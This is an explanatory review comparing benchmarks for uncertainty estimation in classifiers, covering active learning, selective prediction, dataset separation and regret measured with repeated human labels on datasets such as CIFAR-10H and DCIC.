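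The overcounting gets worse in larger batches. The pattern has two possible readings, so there is at most 1 bit to learn about it, but the individual scores of a thousand pictures of it would add up to 531 bits. Some approximations that take less compute have the same defect. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) finds that one common approximation to the information gain sums the scores of the examples in a batch, so it can't account for redundancy between them.

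Exact joint scoring quickly becomes expensive, because a batch of ten inputs with ten classes has ten billion possible combinations of labels.

BatchBALD and EPIG both rely on joint predictions, which give the probability of each combination of answers for several inputs. An ordinary uncertainty score measures how much the candidates disagree about each input, but not whether the candidates that predict disease for one patient also predict it for the next. Two methods could therefore have identical epistemic scores at every input but learn very different things from the same label.

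Wen, Osband and colleagues argue for testing joint predictions directly. The two small ensembles from the first section illustrate what such a test could add. Ensemble A predicts 0.5 and 0.5, and ensemble B predicts 0.1 and 0.9. On a single photograph, both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and lose 1 bit whatever the answer is. If two photographs show the same unfamiliar object, the correct labels must match. Ensemble A gives the observed pair a probability of 0.25 and loses 2 bits. Ensemble B gives it 0.41 and loses 1.29, because its members disagree about what the object is but each gives matching labels a high probability. If the labels were instead independent coin tosses, A would still lose 2 bits and B would lose 2.38 on average.

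So ordinary labels can distinguish ignorance from noise if the test inputs come in related groups. Two photographs picked at random from a large test set usually have little to do with each other, so the joint prediction adds almost nothing to the separate ones. With random inputs, the test would need to score many more of them together.

### From the early image results to a 2026 benchmark

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on Gaussian process classifiers, for which a close approximation to the Bayesian calculation is practical, and reported that it compared favourably with many popular alternatives. Gal and colleagues applied it to image networks in 2017, using MC dropout to produce the disagreement. Bickford Smith and colleagues count that work among BALD's successes, but note that a network with MC dropout doesn't perform the Bayesian updating that the formula assumes. The early image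 results came from smaller networks than today's, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

In 2023, Lüth and colleagues published a critique of how researchers evaluate active learning. The image experiment in the probly benchmark follows their protocol.

Hofman and colleagues ran that benchmark on three datasets. OpenML-6 has 20,000 distorted images of printed capital letters in 26 classes, each described by a few numerical features. OpenML-156 has a million synthetic examples in five classes. On these two they used a small network with two hidden layers and averaged over ten runs. On CIFAR-10 they used a standard image network and five runs, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. OpenML-6 followed the same pattern with ten rounds. For OpenML-156, the paper's main text gives the same numbers as for OpenML-6, but its appendix gives 100 labels at the start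 and 100 more in each of 15 rounds. They retrained every network from scratch after each round.

These are the NAUCs for the most informative comparisons:

| Predictor and selection rule | Letters | OpenML-156 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Single network with label smoothing, margin | **0.971** | **0.893** | 0.819 |
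| MC dropout, epistemic | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| MC dropout, total | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | **0.843** |
| Deep ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | **0.843** |

Hofman and colleagues report that, on the two tabular datasets, no method beat the single network with margin sampling, and most failed to beat the single network with random choice. Their results support this on OpenML-156, where none of the 19 uncertainty methods reached the 0.875 of random choice with either kind of score. The methods did much better on the letters dataset, where 12 of 18 beat random choice with their epistemic scores and MC dropout slightly beat margin sampling.

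They also say that the calibration methods, which adjust a single network's probabilities and contain no epistemic estimate, performed best on the tabular data. This is true of label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less extreme probabilities. But two other calibration methods, which rescale the outputs after training, did worse than plain margin sampling on all three datasets. Those methods fit their scaling on held-out labelled data, so they may have done worse because they had fewer labels for training.

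Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty in almost every case. The gap was large on OpenML-156, where only one method did better with its epistemic score. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, and that labels there help the network place those boundaries. On CIFAR-10 the two scores were nearly tied. This fits the earlier evidence that the dataset has few ambiguous photographs, so its total uncertainty is mostly epistemic.

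I suspect that pool size also affected the results. After the test data are removed, OpenML-156 has about 800,000 candidates and the letters dataset has 16,000. If BALD-like scores pick out the oddest inputs in a pool, they should do more harm in the larger one, which is where the performance of the epistemic scores collapsed. The benchmark didn't vary the pool size, so this is only a guess. The letters pool is so small that by the last round the network has labels for 11,000 of the 16,000 candidates, which leaves little to choose from.

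### When the better predictor gets the credit

On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble that chose examples by its epistemic score reached 0.843, and a single network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 0.794. A paper that reported only these two numbers could credit the whole gain of 0.049 to epistemic uncertainty.

But the ensemble is a better classifier even when the examples to label are chosen at random. Hofman and colleagues report that ensembles with random choice matched the single network with margin sampling, at about 0.815. So roughly 0.021 of the gain comes from averaging ten networks, and the remaining 0.028 comes from choosing which examples to label. Choosing by total uncertainty gives the same 0.028 as choosing by epistemic uncertainty, and margin sampling remained the best strategy overall. The experiment is good evidence for using ensembles and choosing examples carefully, but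 not for basing that choice on the epistemic part.

DUQ and VBLL, which each use one network, both reached 0.824. Hofman and colleagues say this is close to the ensembles, and take it as a sign that ensembling isn't the only source of improvement. But 0.824 is closer to the score of the single network with margin sampling (0.815) than to that of the deep ensemble.

The confound can also make an uncertainty score look worse than it is. Evidential learning had a NAUC of 0.177 on the letters, where the ordinary network had 0.934 when the examples to label were chosen at random. An accuracy that low suggests that the evidential network failed to train properly, in which case the result is weak evidence about its uncertainty score.

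A fair test of an epistemic score would hold the predictor fixed and change only the selection rule. The same ensemble would be run from the same starting labels with random selection, margin sampling and its epistemic score. The probly benchmark includes such controls, so its results are more useful than a table with one row per method. A stricter test would use each rule to choose examples to label, then train the same ordinary network on each labelled set, so that the final accuracy depends only on the labels.

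Each comparison also needs several runs, since the starting labels and the network's random initialisation both affect the curve. On OpenML-156, label smoothing beat plain margin sampling by 0.003, which is less than the reported spread of 0.004 for each method.

The pool matters as much as the controls. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images of ten kinds of object, and people have already removed everything else. Random choice does well there because nearly every label is useful. A hospital's archive would contain repeat images, unreadable ones and perhaps a few that don't belong, and a method that does best on CIFAR-10 might fill its first batch with copies of one bad image. Testing on such an archive is harder because someone has to label all of it before the experiment can start.

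Labels used for tuning should count towards the budget too. Holding back a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training photographs to choose settings would use 5,000 labels, five times as many as the network starts with.

### Poor estimates or the wrong principle

Hofman and colleagues defend epistemic uncertainty, arguing that the weak results may be "a matter of practice rather than of principle", because a selection rule can only be as good as the estimate it uses.

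This argument has some support. Mutual information can be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty when the model has seen few examples, as the first section described, and active learning starts with few. BALD also did well in the tests by Houlsby and colleagues, where the Bayesian approximation was good.

The choice of epistemic measure also matters. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman and colleagues report that an epistemic score built from the zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, consistently beat other measures in active learning. That score is zero unless some candidate models favour a different class from the average, so it concentrates on inputs where the predicted class might change. Margin sampling does something similar with a single network. Learning curves usually plot accuracy, which improves only when predicted classes change, so it makes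 sense that both do well. Most methods in the probly benchmark used entropy-based scores, and the benchmark compared alternative measures on selective prediction and dataset separation but not on active learning.

The defence fails in one respect, though, because better estimates can't fix the rule "label the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty". The rule ignores how much a label would help on other inputs. When Paplhám and colleagues chose inputs to label by the true regret, which is what a perfect epistemic estimate would give, the labels were generally less useful than those chosen with ordinary scores such as entropy.

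A narrower version of the defence still holds. Expected error reduction also concerns missing knowledge, and a method with accurate joint predictions could estimate it well through EPIG. The probly experiment can't show whether current methods are good enough for that, because it computes epistemic scores for each input separately and fills each batch with the highest-scoring inputs. A weak result there is evidence against BALD-style selection from large pools, but the same ensemble might still beat margin sampling if it chose whole batches for their effect on the target inputs.

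## Running several tests on the same models

Comparing a method's ranks on two tests is risky when the results come from different studies, because the network, data and tuning usually differ too. Band and colleagues avoided this problem on retinal scans by running referral and dataset separation on the same twelve models. Other studies have also run several tests on the same models, with more methods or more uncertainty scores, mostly using ordinary test data with one label per input.

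### Nineteen methods and thirteen measures

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplements nineteen methods and compares them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It lists thirteen tasks, but several are different measures of the same thing. Three concern how well the score identifies errors, three concern withholding predictions, and four use repeated human labels. Only one tests dataset separation, and none involves active learning.

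For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They chose each method's settings by how well its uncertainty estimates identified wrong predictions on validation images, then repeated the training with five random seeds. The ImageNet results cover eighteen methods, without DUQ, which was too unstable and needed too much memory.

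A method that makes several predictions per image can combine them into one score in many ways, such as the entropy of their average or the mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen and reported the best one for each task. Methods that make only one prediction used their standard score, so they had fewer chances to do well by luck. This makes the plain network's strong results more convincing.

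| Test on ImageNet | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Telling corrupted photographs from clean ones | The Mahalanobis method did best. DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675 |
| Ranking wrong predictions above right ones | Two evidential methods did best. Most others were within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC |
| Accuracy after withholding predictions | Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, and few beat the plain network |
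| Calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy) | Two methods that adjust a trained network using held-out data improved greatly on the plain network |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representations lie from the average representation of each class. It does this at several layers and uses a small classifier, trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, to combine the distances. The method was best at one task but worst at ranking predictions on ordinary photographs by their chance of error.

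Its success at separation also depended on the strength of the corruptions. Its small classifier had trained on corruptions of the same strength as those in the main test. At the next strength up, ensembles did better than it, and at the two highest strengths it did worse than the plain network.

Scores that measure disagreement, which are meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, were often not the best at separating foreign images from familiar ones. Average entropy, the usual aleatoric score, did better in most cases. This may be because the foreign images were damaged versions of the familiar ones. A heavily blurred photograph is unfamiliar to the network, but it may also be hard for anyone to recognise, so a good aleatoric score could reasonably flag it. In the Shifts weather data, where the new inputs came from other climates, mutual information separated them much better than total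 uncertainty did.

The ranking of methods also changed with the dataset. The rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was 0.37 for dataset separation and 0.53 for accuracy after withholding predictions. It was at most 0.5 on nine of the thirteen measures, and the best method differed between the two datasets on nine. On ImageNet, a network's ability to identify its own errors stayed almost constant as stronger corruptions pushed accuracy below 25%, while on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy.

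Mucsányi and colleagues used two versions of the area under the abstention curve that both aim to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy, but the two gave different results. One nearly matched the AUROC for identifying errors (correlation 0.98), while the other stayed close to the uncorrected area.

### Aleatoric and epistemic estimates that rise together

Twelve of the methods use the entropy decomposition to produce separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. If the scores follow bell curves, the two estimates put about 79% of randomly chosen pairs of images in the same order at a correlation of 0.78, and about 96% at 0.99.

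The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are partly correlated because neither can be negative and they add up to the total uncertainty. When the averaged prediction is confident, the total is close to zero, so both estimates must be too. A test set with many easy images will therefore contain many on which both estimates are low.

The data can also produce a correlation, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and a network has had less chance to learn about them. Using repeated human labels, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the plain network's entropy, so two scores can overlap much less on the same images.

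The pretrained starting point can't explain the pattern, though it might have reduced disagreement among ensemble members. On CIFAR-10, the networks were trained from scratch, and the correlation was still at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Varying the amount of training data tests the decomposition more directly. Mucsányi and colleagues trained on 10%, 50% and all of the CIFAR-10 training set and always tested on the same photographs. For a deep ensemble, going from 10% to all of the data reduced the average epistemic estimate from 0.161 to 0.037, as it should. But the aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although the photographs were just as ambiguous as before. Much of the aleatoric estimate at 10% therefore measured uncertainty that more data could reduce.

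The epistemic estimate can still be useful, because two highly correlated scores can differ on the inputs that matter for a task, as they did in the Shifts weather data. But a good result for an epistemic score on one of these tests may have little to do with its being epistemic, since the aleatoric score would often have given a similar ranking.

### Scores built from different losses

Another way to compare tests is to keep a method's predictions and change the formula that turns them into an uncertainty score. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman and colleagues do this with three losses: log loss, Brier loss and zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers. Each loss gives a score for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic score under log loss is mutual information.

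The selective prediction test used a random forest of 20 decision trees on CoverType, a table of land measurements for predicting forest type. The test was run three times on 10,000 rows, and the kept predictions were graded with each loss in turn. The total uncertainty score built from the same loss as the grading gave the lowest error. Matching the losses mattered most when the test counted wrong answers, and total uncertainty did better than either of its parts. The same pattern held on a dataset of poker hands.

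On CIFAR-10 the choice of loss hardly mattered. On average, the network put 98.9% of its probability on the two most likely classes, and when there are only two classes, all three total scores rank the inputs identically. An image benchmark with such confident predictions can't show whether matching the score to the loss helps.

The dataset-separation tests used only the epistemic scores. These are some of the AUROCs:

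| Familiar data | Foreign data | Method | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | **0.860** | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Deep ensemble | **0.872** | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Laplace approximation | **0.789** | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | MC dropout | **0.969** | 0.580 | 0.857 |
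| ImageNet | SVHN | Laplace approximation | **0.994** | 0.956 | 0.983 |

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights, in this case only those of the last layer, and samples sets of weights from it to produce several predictions. ImageNet-O contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes.

Mutual information was best in every comparison, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over the Brier score was between 0.004 and 0.013. The zero-one score did much worse there, probably because of ties. It is zero whenever all the candidate models favour the same class. If they agree on the class for 90% of familiar images and 40% of foreign ones, both images score zero in 36% of familiar-foreign pairs, and each of these pairs counts as half a success. In another 4%, only the familiar image has a positive score, which counts as a failure. The AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.78, even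 if the score ranks every other pair correctly.

In active learning, the zero-one score did best. Hofman and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images, using small networks with MC dropout. Depending on the dataset, they started with between 100 and 1,000 labels and added that many again in each of 50 rounds.

Mutual information did best at dataset separation but not at active learning. The comparison included only epistemic scores, so it doesn't show whether mutual information beats total uncertainty at separation, or whether the zero-one score beats margin sampling at active learning. The tasks also used different models and data, with random forests for most of the selective prediction, large image networks for separation and small networks for active learning. In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 comparison, the ranking of methods changed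 between datasets, so some of the difference between tasks here could come from the data. The effect of ties is still a reason to expect the zero-one score to do badly at separation on other data.

### One network design on ImageNet

The probly benchmark by Hofman and colleagues keeps more of the setup fixed, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averaging three runs for both selective prediction and dataset separation. For selective prediction, they ranked images by total uncertainty where a method defines it and reported the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. For separation, they used the epistemic score.

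The single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, though some methods beat it, including several that represent uncertainty by a set of plausible predictions instead of a distribution over them. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the choice of representation matters less for this task than how a method builds its ensemble.

The single network did clearly worse than the deep ensemble and some other methods at separating ImageNet from very different images. The score changed along with the task, so the experiment can't show how much of the ensemble's advantage comes from using disagreement.

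Evidential methods did poorly on both tests in probly. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the same two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, were the best at ranking wrong predictions above right ones in uncertainty on ImageNet, but these methods were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when only methods of similar accuracy were compared. They also fell behind on the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is close to what probly measures.

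Suppose a plain network has an accuracy of 78.5% and a failure AUROC of 0.85, and an evidential network has 75% and 0.88. The formula from the section on selective prediction gives an AUGRC (lower is better) of 0.048 for the plain network and 0.054 for the evidential one. The plain network therefore leaves fewer undetected errors overall, even though the evidential one is better at identifying its own errors.

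### Sets and distributions from the same predictions

A comparison of representations is fairer if they all use the same predictions. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* compares them this way on six predictive models and fourteen benchmarks, running each configuration ten times. The distribution-based version weights every member's prediction equally. The set-based version takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, and treats every distribution within those limits as plausible. This set of distributions is called a credal set.

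The two can rank inputs differently even though they start from identical numbers. Suppose ten ensemble members answer a yes/no question about two images:

| Image | Members' probability of yes | Mutual information | Width of the interval | Highest minus lowest entropy in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 from nine members, 0.1 from one | 0.21 bits | **0.8** | **0.53 bits** |
| Y | 0.8 from five members, 0.2 from five | **0.28 bits** | 0.6 | 0.28 bits |

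Mutual information ranks Y as more uncertain because the members are evenly divided on it. Both set-based scores rank X as more uncertain because they depend only on the most extreme members, not on how many agree with them. Whether that is useful depends on why the tenth member differs from the others. It may have learned something that the others did not, or its training may have gone badly.

The study tested three scores for each representation, and neither representation was better with all three. The differences between the representations were clearer in dataset separation than in selective prediction.

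That could mean separation is the more sensitive test of epistemic uncertainty. But the study ranked inputs by epistemic uncertainty on both tests, and the best score for selective prediction is total uncertainty. For this reason, Hofman and colleagues call it "somewhat questionable" to judge epistemic scores by accuracy–rejection curves. Errors caused by ambiguity add noise to these curves and could hide real differences between two epistemic scores.

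### Why the tests cannot judge one another

These studies contain many counterexamples to the claim that one method is best for every use. It is much harder to tell which of the tests measures epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, a deep ensemble clearly beats a single network at separation, but the single network is competitive at selective prediction. Two explanations fit these results equally well. The ensemble may estimate missing knowledge better, but this doesn't show up in selective prediction because so many errors come from ambiguous images. Or the separation test may reward sensitivity to unusual textures, which has little to do with what the network has failed to learn.

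Agreement between tests doesn't show that they measure epistemic uncertainty, because they may all reward something else that good methods share, such as accuracy. In the ImageNet comparison, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve mostly followed accuracy, and only the separation AUROC had little correlation with the other measures. Readers could take this as evidence that the other measures miss epistemic uncertainty or that separation measures something unrelated, depending on whether they already think separation is the right test.

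Mucsányi and colleagues would like to define epistemic uncertainty as how much a model's prediction would vary if it were trained on a fresh sample of data. Measuring this would require training many networks on many datasets, so they use dataset separation as a substitute. Their conclusion that the Mahalanobis score represents epistemic uncertainty best depends on that substitute. But a classifier that has seen blurred photographs can learn to recognise blur without any information about how a model's predictions would change with new training data.

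### Seeds, tuning and shared authors

The studies repeated their experiments three to ten times, but the repetitions don't all measure the same kind of variation. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, each CIFAR-10 run used newly trained networks. The ImageNet runs reused a pretrained network and drew a new sample of test images each time, so their small standard deviations, often about 0.002, leave out variation from training. The five ImageNet seeds used by Mucsányi and colleagues all started from the same pretrained weights, so their results may also understate this variation.

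Three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the one calculated from three runs. Gaps of a few thousandths between methods may therefore be due to chance.

Tuning can favour one test over the others. Mucsányi and colleagues chose settings that helped each method identify its errors, then used those settings for every task. This is realistic for a developer who will deploy one model, but a method tuned for separation might have ranked higher on that test. The RETINA Benchmark showed that such effects can be large. Ideally, a study would tune each method separately for each task and report all the results, though this would multiply the computation.

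Some of the evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Paul Hofman, Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier wrote the study of losses and are co-authors of probly. Jakub Paplhám, who worked on the regret-based approach to epistemic uncertainty, is another co-author of probly. Siu Lun Chau co-wrote the comparison of sets and distributions and helped develop one of the set-based scores it tests. This doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers who share a framework tend to choose similar scores and datasets, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

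Jaeger and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues and the probly team all found, with different methods and code, that it is hard to beat a plain network at selective prediction. The evidence that mutual information has an advantage at dataset separation is weaker. Mutual information was the best of three epistemic scores in one team's experiments, but Mucsányi and colleagues often got better separation from scores that don't measure disagreement.

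## Measuring avoidable error with repeated human labels

None of the tests on the same models measured regret, the avoidable part of a model's error. Estimating regret on real data takes many human labels per input, so that the share of people who chose each answer can approximate that answer's true probability. Paplhám and colleagues used such datasets to check whether the usual tests favour the same methods as a test of regret.

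### From label counts to regret

They used three sources of data:

- CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, covers only the CIFAR-10 test photographs, with about fifty labels each. The training photographs still have one.
- DCIC, a suite that Schmarje and colleagues published in 2022, includes eight real datasets with several labels per image. The subjects include microscopy, plankton and tree species.
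- APPA-REAL, from 2017, has several guesses of a person's age for each photograph of a face.

Suppose fifty people label one photograph, and 40 say cat, 8 say dog and 2 say deer (these counts are invented). A model gives cat 0.60, dog 0.30, deer 0.05 and the seven other classes 0.05 between them. Under log loss, the regret is the sum over the answers of the share of labels times the logarithm of that share divided by the model's probability:

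| Answer | Labels | Share of labels | Model's probability | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.230 |
| Dog | 8 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −0.101 |
| Deer | 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.009 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The model's average loss over the fifty labels is 0.72 nats. A predictor that gave exactly the observed label shares would have an average loss of 0.60 nats, so the model's regret is 0.12 nats.

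To score age estimates, Paplhám and colleagues use the absolute error in years. If five people guess 28, 30, 30, 32 and 40, the best single answer is the median, 30, which is 2.8 years from the guesses on average. A model that answers 35 is 5 years from them on average, so its regret is 5 − 2.8 = 2.2 years.

Even with fifty labels per image, the observed share of "cat" will typically be off by about 0.06 if its true probability is 0.8. These errors also raise the measured regret, because even a model that predicted the true probabilities exactly would differ from the observed shares. For an image with three reasonably common answers, they add about 0.02 nats on average with fifty labels and about 0.1 with ten. An extra 0.02 is small next to the average regret of 0.34 nats that an MC dropout network had on CIFAR-10H, but an extra 0.1 would be a problem when evaluating a good model.

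### The regret–coverage curve

The regret–coverage curve works like the risk–coverage curve, but it plots the average regret of the kept predictions instead of their average error. Consider the photograph above together with three others:

| Photograph | Bayes risk | Regret | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, which the model recognises | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Even split between cat and dog, which the model predicts exactly | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
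| Clear cat, to which the model gives only 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The photograph with 40, 8 and 2 labels | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Ranking the photographs by regret keeps the even split first and the badly predicted cat last. The average regret is 0, 0.01, 0.047 and 0.185 when one, two, three and four photographs are kept, and the area under the curve is the average of these values, 0.060. Ranking by true risk, which is ideal for selective prediction, keeps the badly predicted cat second and has an area of 0.180. A random ranking has an expected area of 0.185.

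Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area as in the NAURC, so that the best possible ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Ranking by true risk, the perfect uncertainty score for selective prediction, gets 0.96 on this scale, so it would look almost useless on this tiny dataset.

### Fourteen methods under four tests

The study trained fourteen methods from the probly package on CIFAR-10, with three random seeds each, including deep ensembles, MC dropout, evidential networks and several single-pass methods. It used each method's epistemic score for dataset separation, selective prediction and the regret test on the same networks, but active learning required retraining after every round of new labels.

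On DCIC they added a fifteenth method and fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On APPA-REAL they used five seeds and trained small classifiers on the features of a fixed network already trained to estimate age. The next table gives the rank correlation between each test's ordering of the methods and the regret test's ordering.

| Test | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
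| Dataset separation, near sets | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Dataset separation, far sets | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | **0.96** | **0.81** | **0.92** |
| Regret test with a different seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that the regret test gives a fairly stable ranking, so random variation between training runs can't explain the low correlations. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets where the rankings from different seeds did not agree reliably.

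Some individual methods on CIFAR-10H moved a long way between tests. Here are the ranks of four of them out of fourteen, with the area under the regret–coverage curve in nats before rescaling:

| Method | Separation, near | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret test | Area before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.14 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0.16 |
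| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| SNGP (a single-pass method) | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.12 |

The evidential network was the best at ranking its own avoidable errors, but it made so many of them that its unscaled area was the worst of all fourteen methods. Its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.9% for the deep ensemble. The rescaled area is the right measure for judging the uncertainty score, but a clinic choosing a whole system should look at the unscaled area.

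The regret test and dataset separation results differed most on DCIC. DDU had the highest average separation AUROC of the fifteen methods, 0.921, but came fourteenth on the regret test with an average area of 0.949, close to that of a random ranking. A developer who picked DDU for its separation score would have had almost no help finding the images that the network could have predicted better.

### The exception on APPA-REAL

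On APPA-REAL, dataset separation agreed moderately with the regret test. The near set contains only faces with no human age to estimate, such as drawings, dolls and animals, which face-detection software found in a large web collection. The far sets are ordinary photographs of objects and scenes.

Whether separation was a tolerable substitute for the regret test depended on how the networks were trained. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.47 when the networks learned from all the age guesses for each face, but fell to 0.17 and 0.02 when they learned from only the median guess.

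A simple classifier trained on the fixed network's features separated the near-set faces from APPA-REAL with an AUROC of 0.983, but the fourteen epistemic scores reached only 0.480 to 0.675. The scores captured little of the information in the features that distinguishes the two sets. Some of that information was unrelated to age, since the same kind of classifier also separated APPA-REAL from ordinary single faces in the web collection, with an AUROC of 0.936.

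### Why selective prediction agrees

Selective prediction rewards scores that rank inputs by true risk. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up about 69% of that risk, and ranking the test photographs by regret gave nearly the same order as ranking them by risk (rank correlation 0.99). A score that ranks the photographs well by one therefore ranks them well by the other.

Much of this comes from training on single labels. If people split evenly between cat and dog on a photograph, a network trained on one label per image may still give "cat" a probability of 0.95. Its regret is then 0.83 nats, on top of a Bayes risk of 0.69 nats. The ambiguous photograph therefore also has a large avoidable error, because the network is far too confident. A network trained on the shares of labels could predict an even split and have no regret.

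DCIC has repeated labels for its training images too, so Paplhám and colleagues could train the networks with and without the label shares. With single labels, regret made up 59% of the true risk on the median dataset. With the shares it made up only 37%, and the median correlation between risk and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

The clearest change was on the tree dataset Treeversity#6. With one label per image, the method rankings from selective prediction and the regret test had a correlation of 0.98. With the share of labels each class received, the correlation fell to 0.25, although the regret test's rankings from two seeds still had a correlation of 0.82. PostNet, an evidential method, ranked first of fifteen on selective prediction but eleventh on the regret test. BatchEnsemble, a form of ensemble that takes less compute, ranked seventh on selective prediction and first on the regret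 test.

Treeversity#6 is the only clear case of this. On Pig, another DCIC dataset, risk and regret also ordered the images quite differently (0.50), but the two tests still ranked the methods alike (0.81). On QualityMRI, the agreement between the tests fell even further, from 0.90 to −0.27, but the regret rankings of different seeds were unrelated after training on the shares.

On CIFAR-10H, the scores meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty ranked regret better than those meant to measure epistemic uncertainty for 13 of the 14 methods under log loss, with DDU the exception. For the deep ensemble, the rescaled area was 0.450 with the aleatoric score and 0.478 with mutual information. The gaps are mostly small, but the test was designed around epistemic uncertainty, so the epistemic scores should have done better if the two kinds of score measured what their names suggest.

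### Whether separate estimates help

Repeated labels make it possible to check how correlated the true aleatoric and epistemic quantities are. On CIFAR-10H, the Bayes risk and the regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, so good estimates of the two should be highly correlated as well. Mucsányi and colleagues, however, took a high correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates as a sign that it had failed to separate them.

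Paplhám and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, the Pareto gap. In theory, a method with two good estimates could serve clinics with any limits on risk and regret just by reweighting the estimates. The Pareto gap measures how far a method falls short of this.

Each rule for withholding predictions has a coverage, a risk and a regret, which make it a point in three dimensions. The rules that use the true quantities form a surface on which no rule can improve one of the three without worsening another. For each point on this surface, the calculation takes the distance to the nearest point that the method can reach with any weighting of its own two estimates, counting only the dimensions in which the method is worse. The Pareto gap is the average of these distances, rescaled so that 0 means the method reaches the whole surface and 1 is the score of a random ranking. The weights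 and cutoffs come from the test images themselves, so the gap describes the best that the estimates could do. A clinic that had to choose the weights beforehand would probably do worse.

On most of the datasets, the true risk and the regret order the images so similarly that a single score is nearly perfect for every clinic, so the Pareto gap can't show whether separate estimates are useful. The two orderings differ enough to test this on Pig and Treeversity#6. The best weighted sum of a method's two estimates had a smaller gap than its best single estimate, but the median reduction across methods was only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6. The remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28, so there was plenty of room to improve. Current methods seem to gain very little from splitting uncertainty into two parts, even where the split would matter.

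### Labelling where the regret is highest

Because DCIC and APPA-REAL have repeated labels for the images in the pool, Paplhám and colleagues could also run active learning with the current model's true regret as the acquisition function. This is impossible in practice because it requires the labels in advance, but it shows what a perfect estimate of regret would achieve.

On DCIC, most runs started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds. When each new image came with all its labels, choosing by true regret gave average accuracy from 2.8% below to 1.4% above that of random choice. With only the majority label for each image, choosing by true regret did worse than random choice in every seed on six of the seven datasets, by as much as 7.4%. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy and margin, did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

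These averages don't show some late gains. With majority labels, choosing images by true regret gave higher final accuracy than random choice on five of the seven datasets. On Plankton it reached 89.9%, against 87.5% for random choice, although its average over the eight rounds was lower. The images with the highest regret may be a poor choice while the network has been trained on few images, and more useful later.

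High regret under majority labels also often means that people disagree, and training on a single label for such an image could make the network too confident. This is my interpretation, but another experiment is consistent with it. Choosing the images with the highest Bayes risk, which are the most ambiguous, usually did even worse, and on Plankton it cut average accuracy from 87.2% to 80.0%.

On APPA-REAL, choosing by true regret beat random choice for all fourteen methods. For the deep ensemble, the average error over ten rounds was 6.12 years with true regret, 6.32 with random choice and 6.09 with the ensemble's own epistemic score. For ten of the methods, at least one of the method's own uncertainty scores did better than true regret. The two experiments differ in the task, the network and the number of labels per round, so it is hard to tell why true regret was useful for ages but not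 for classes.

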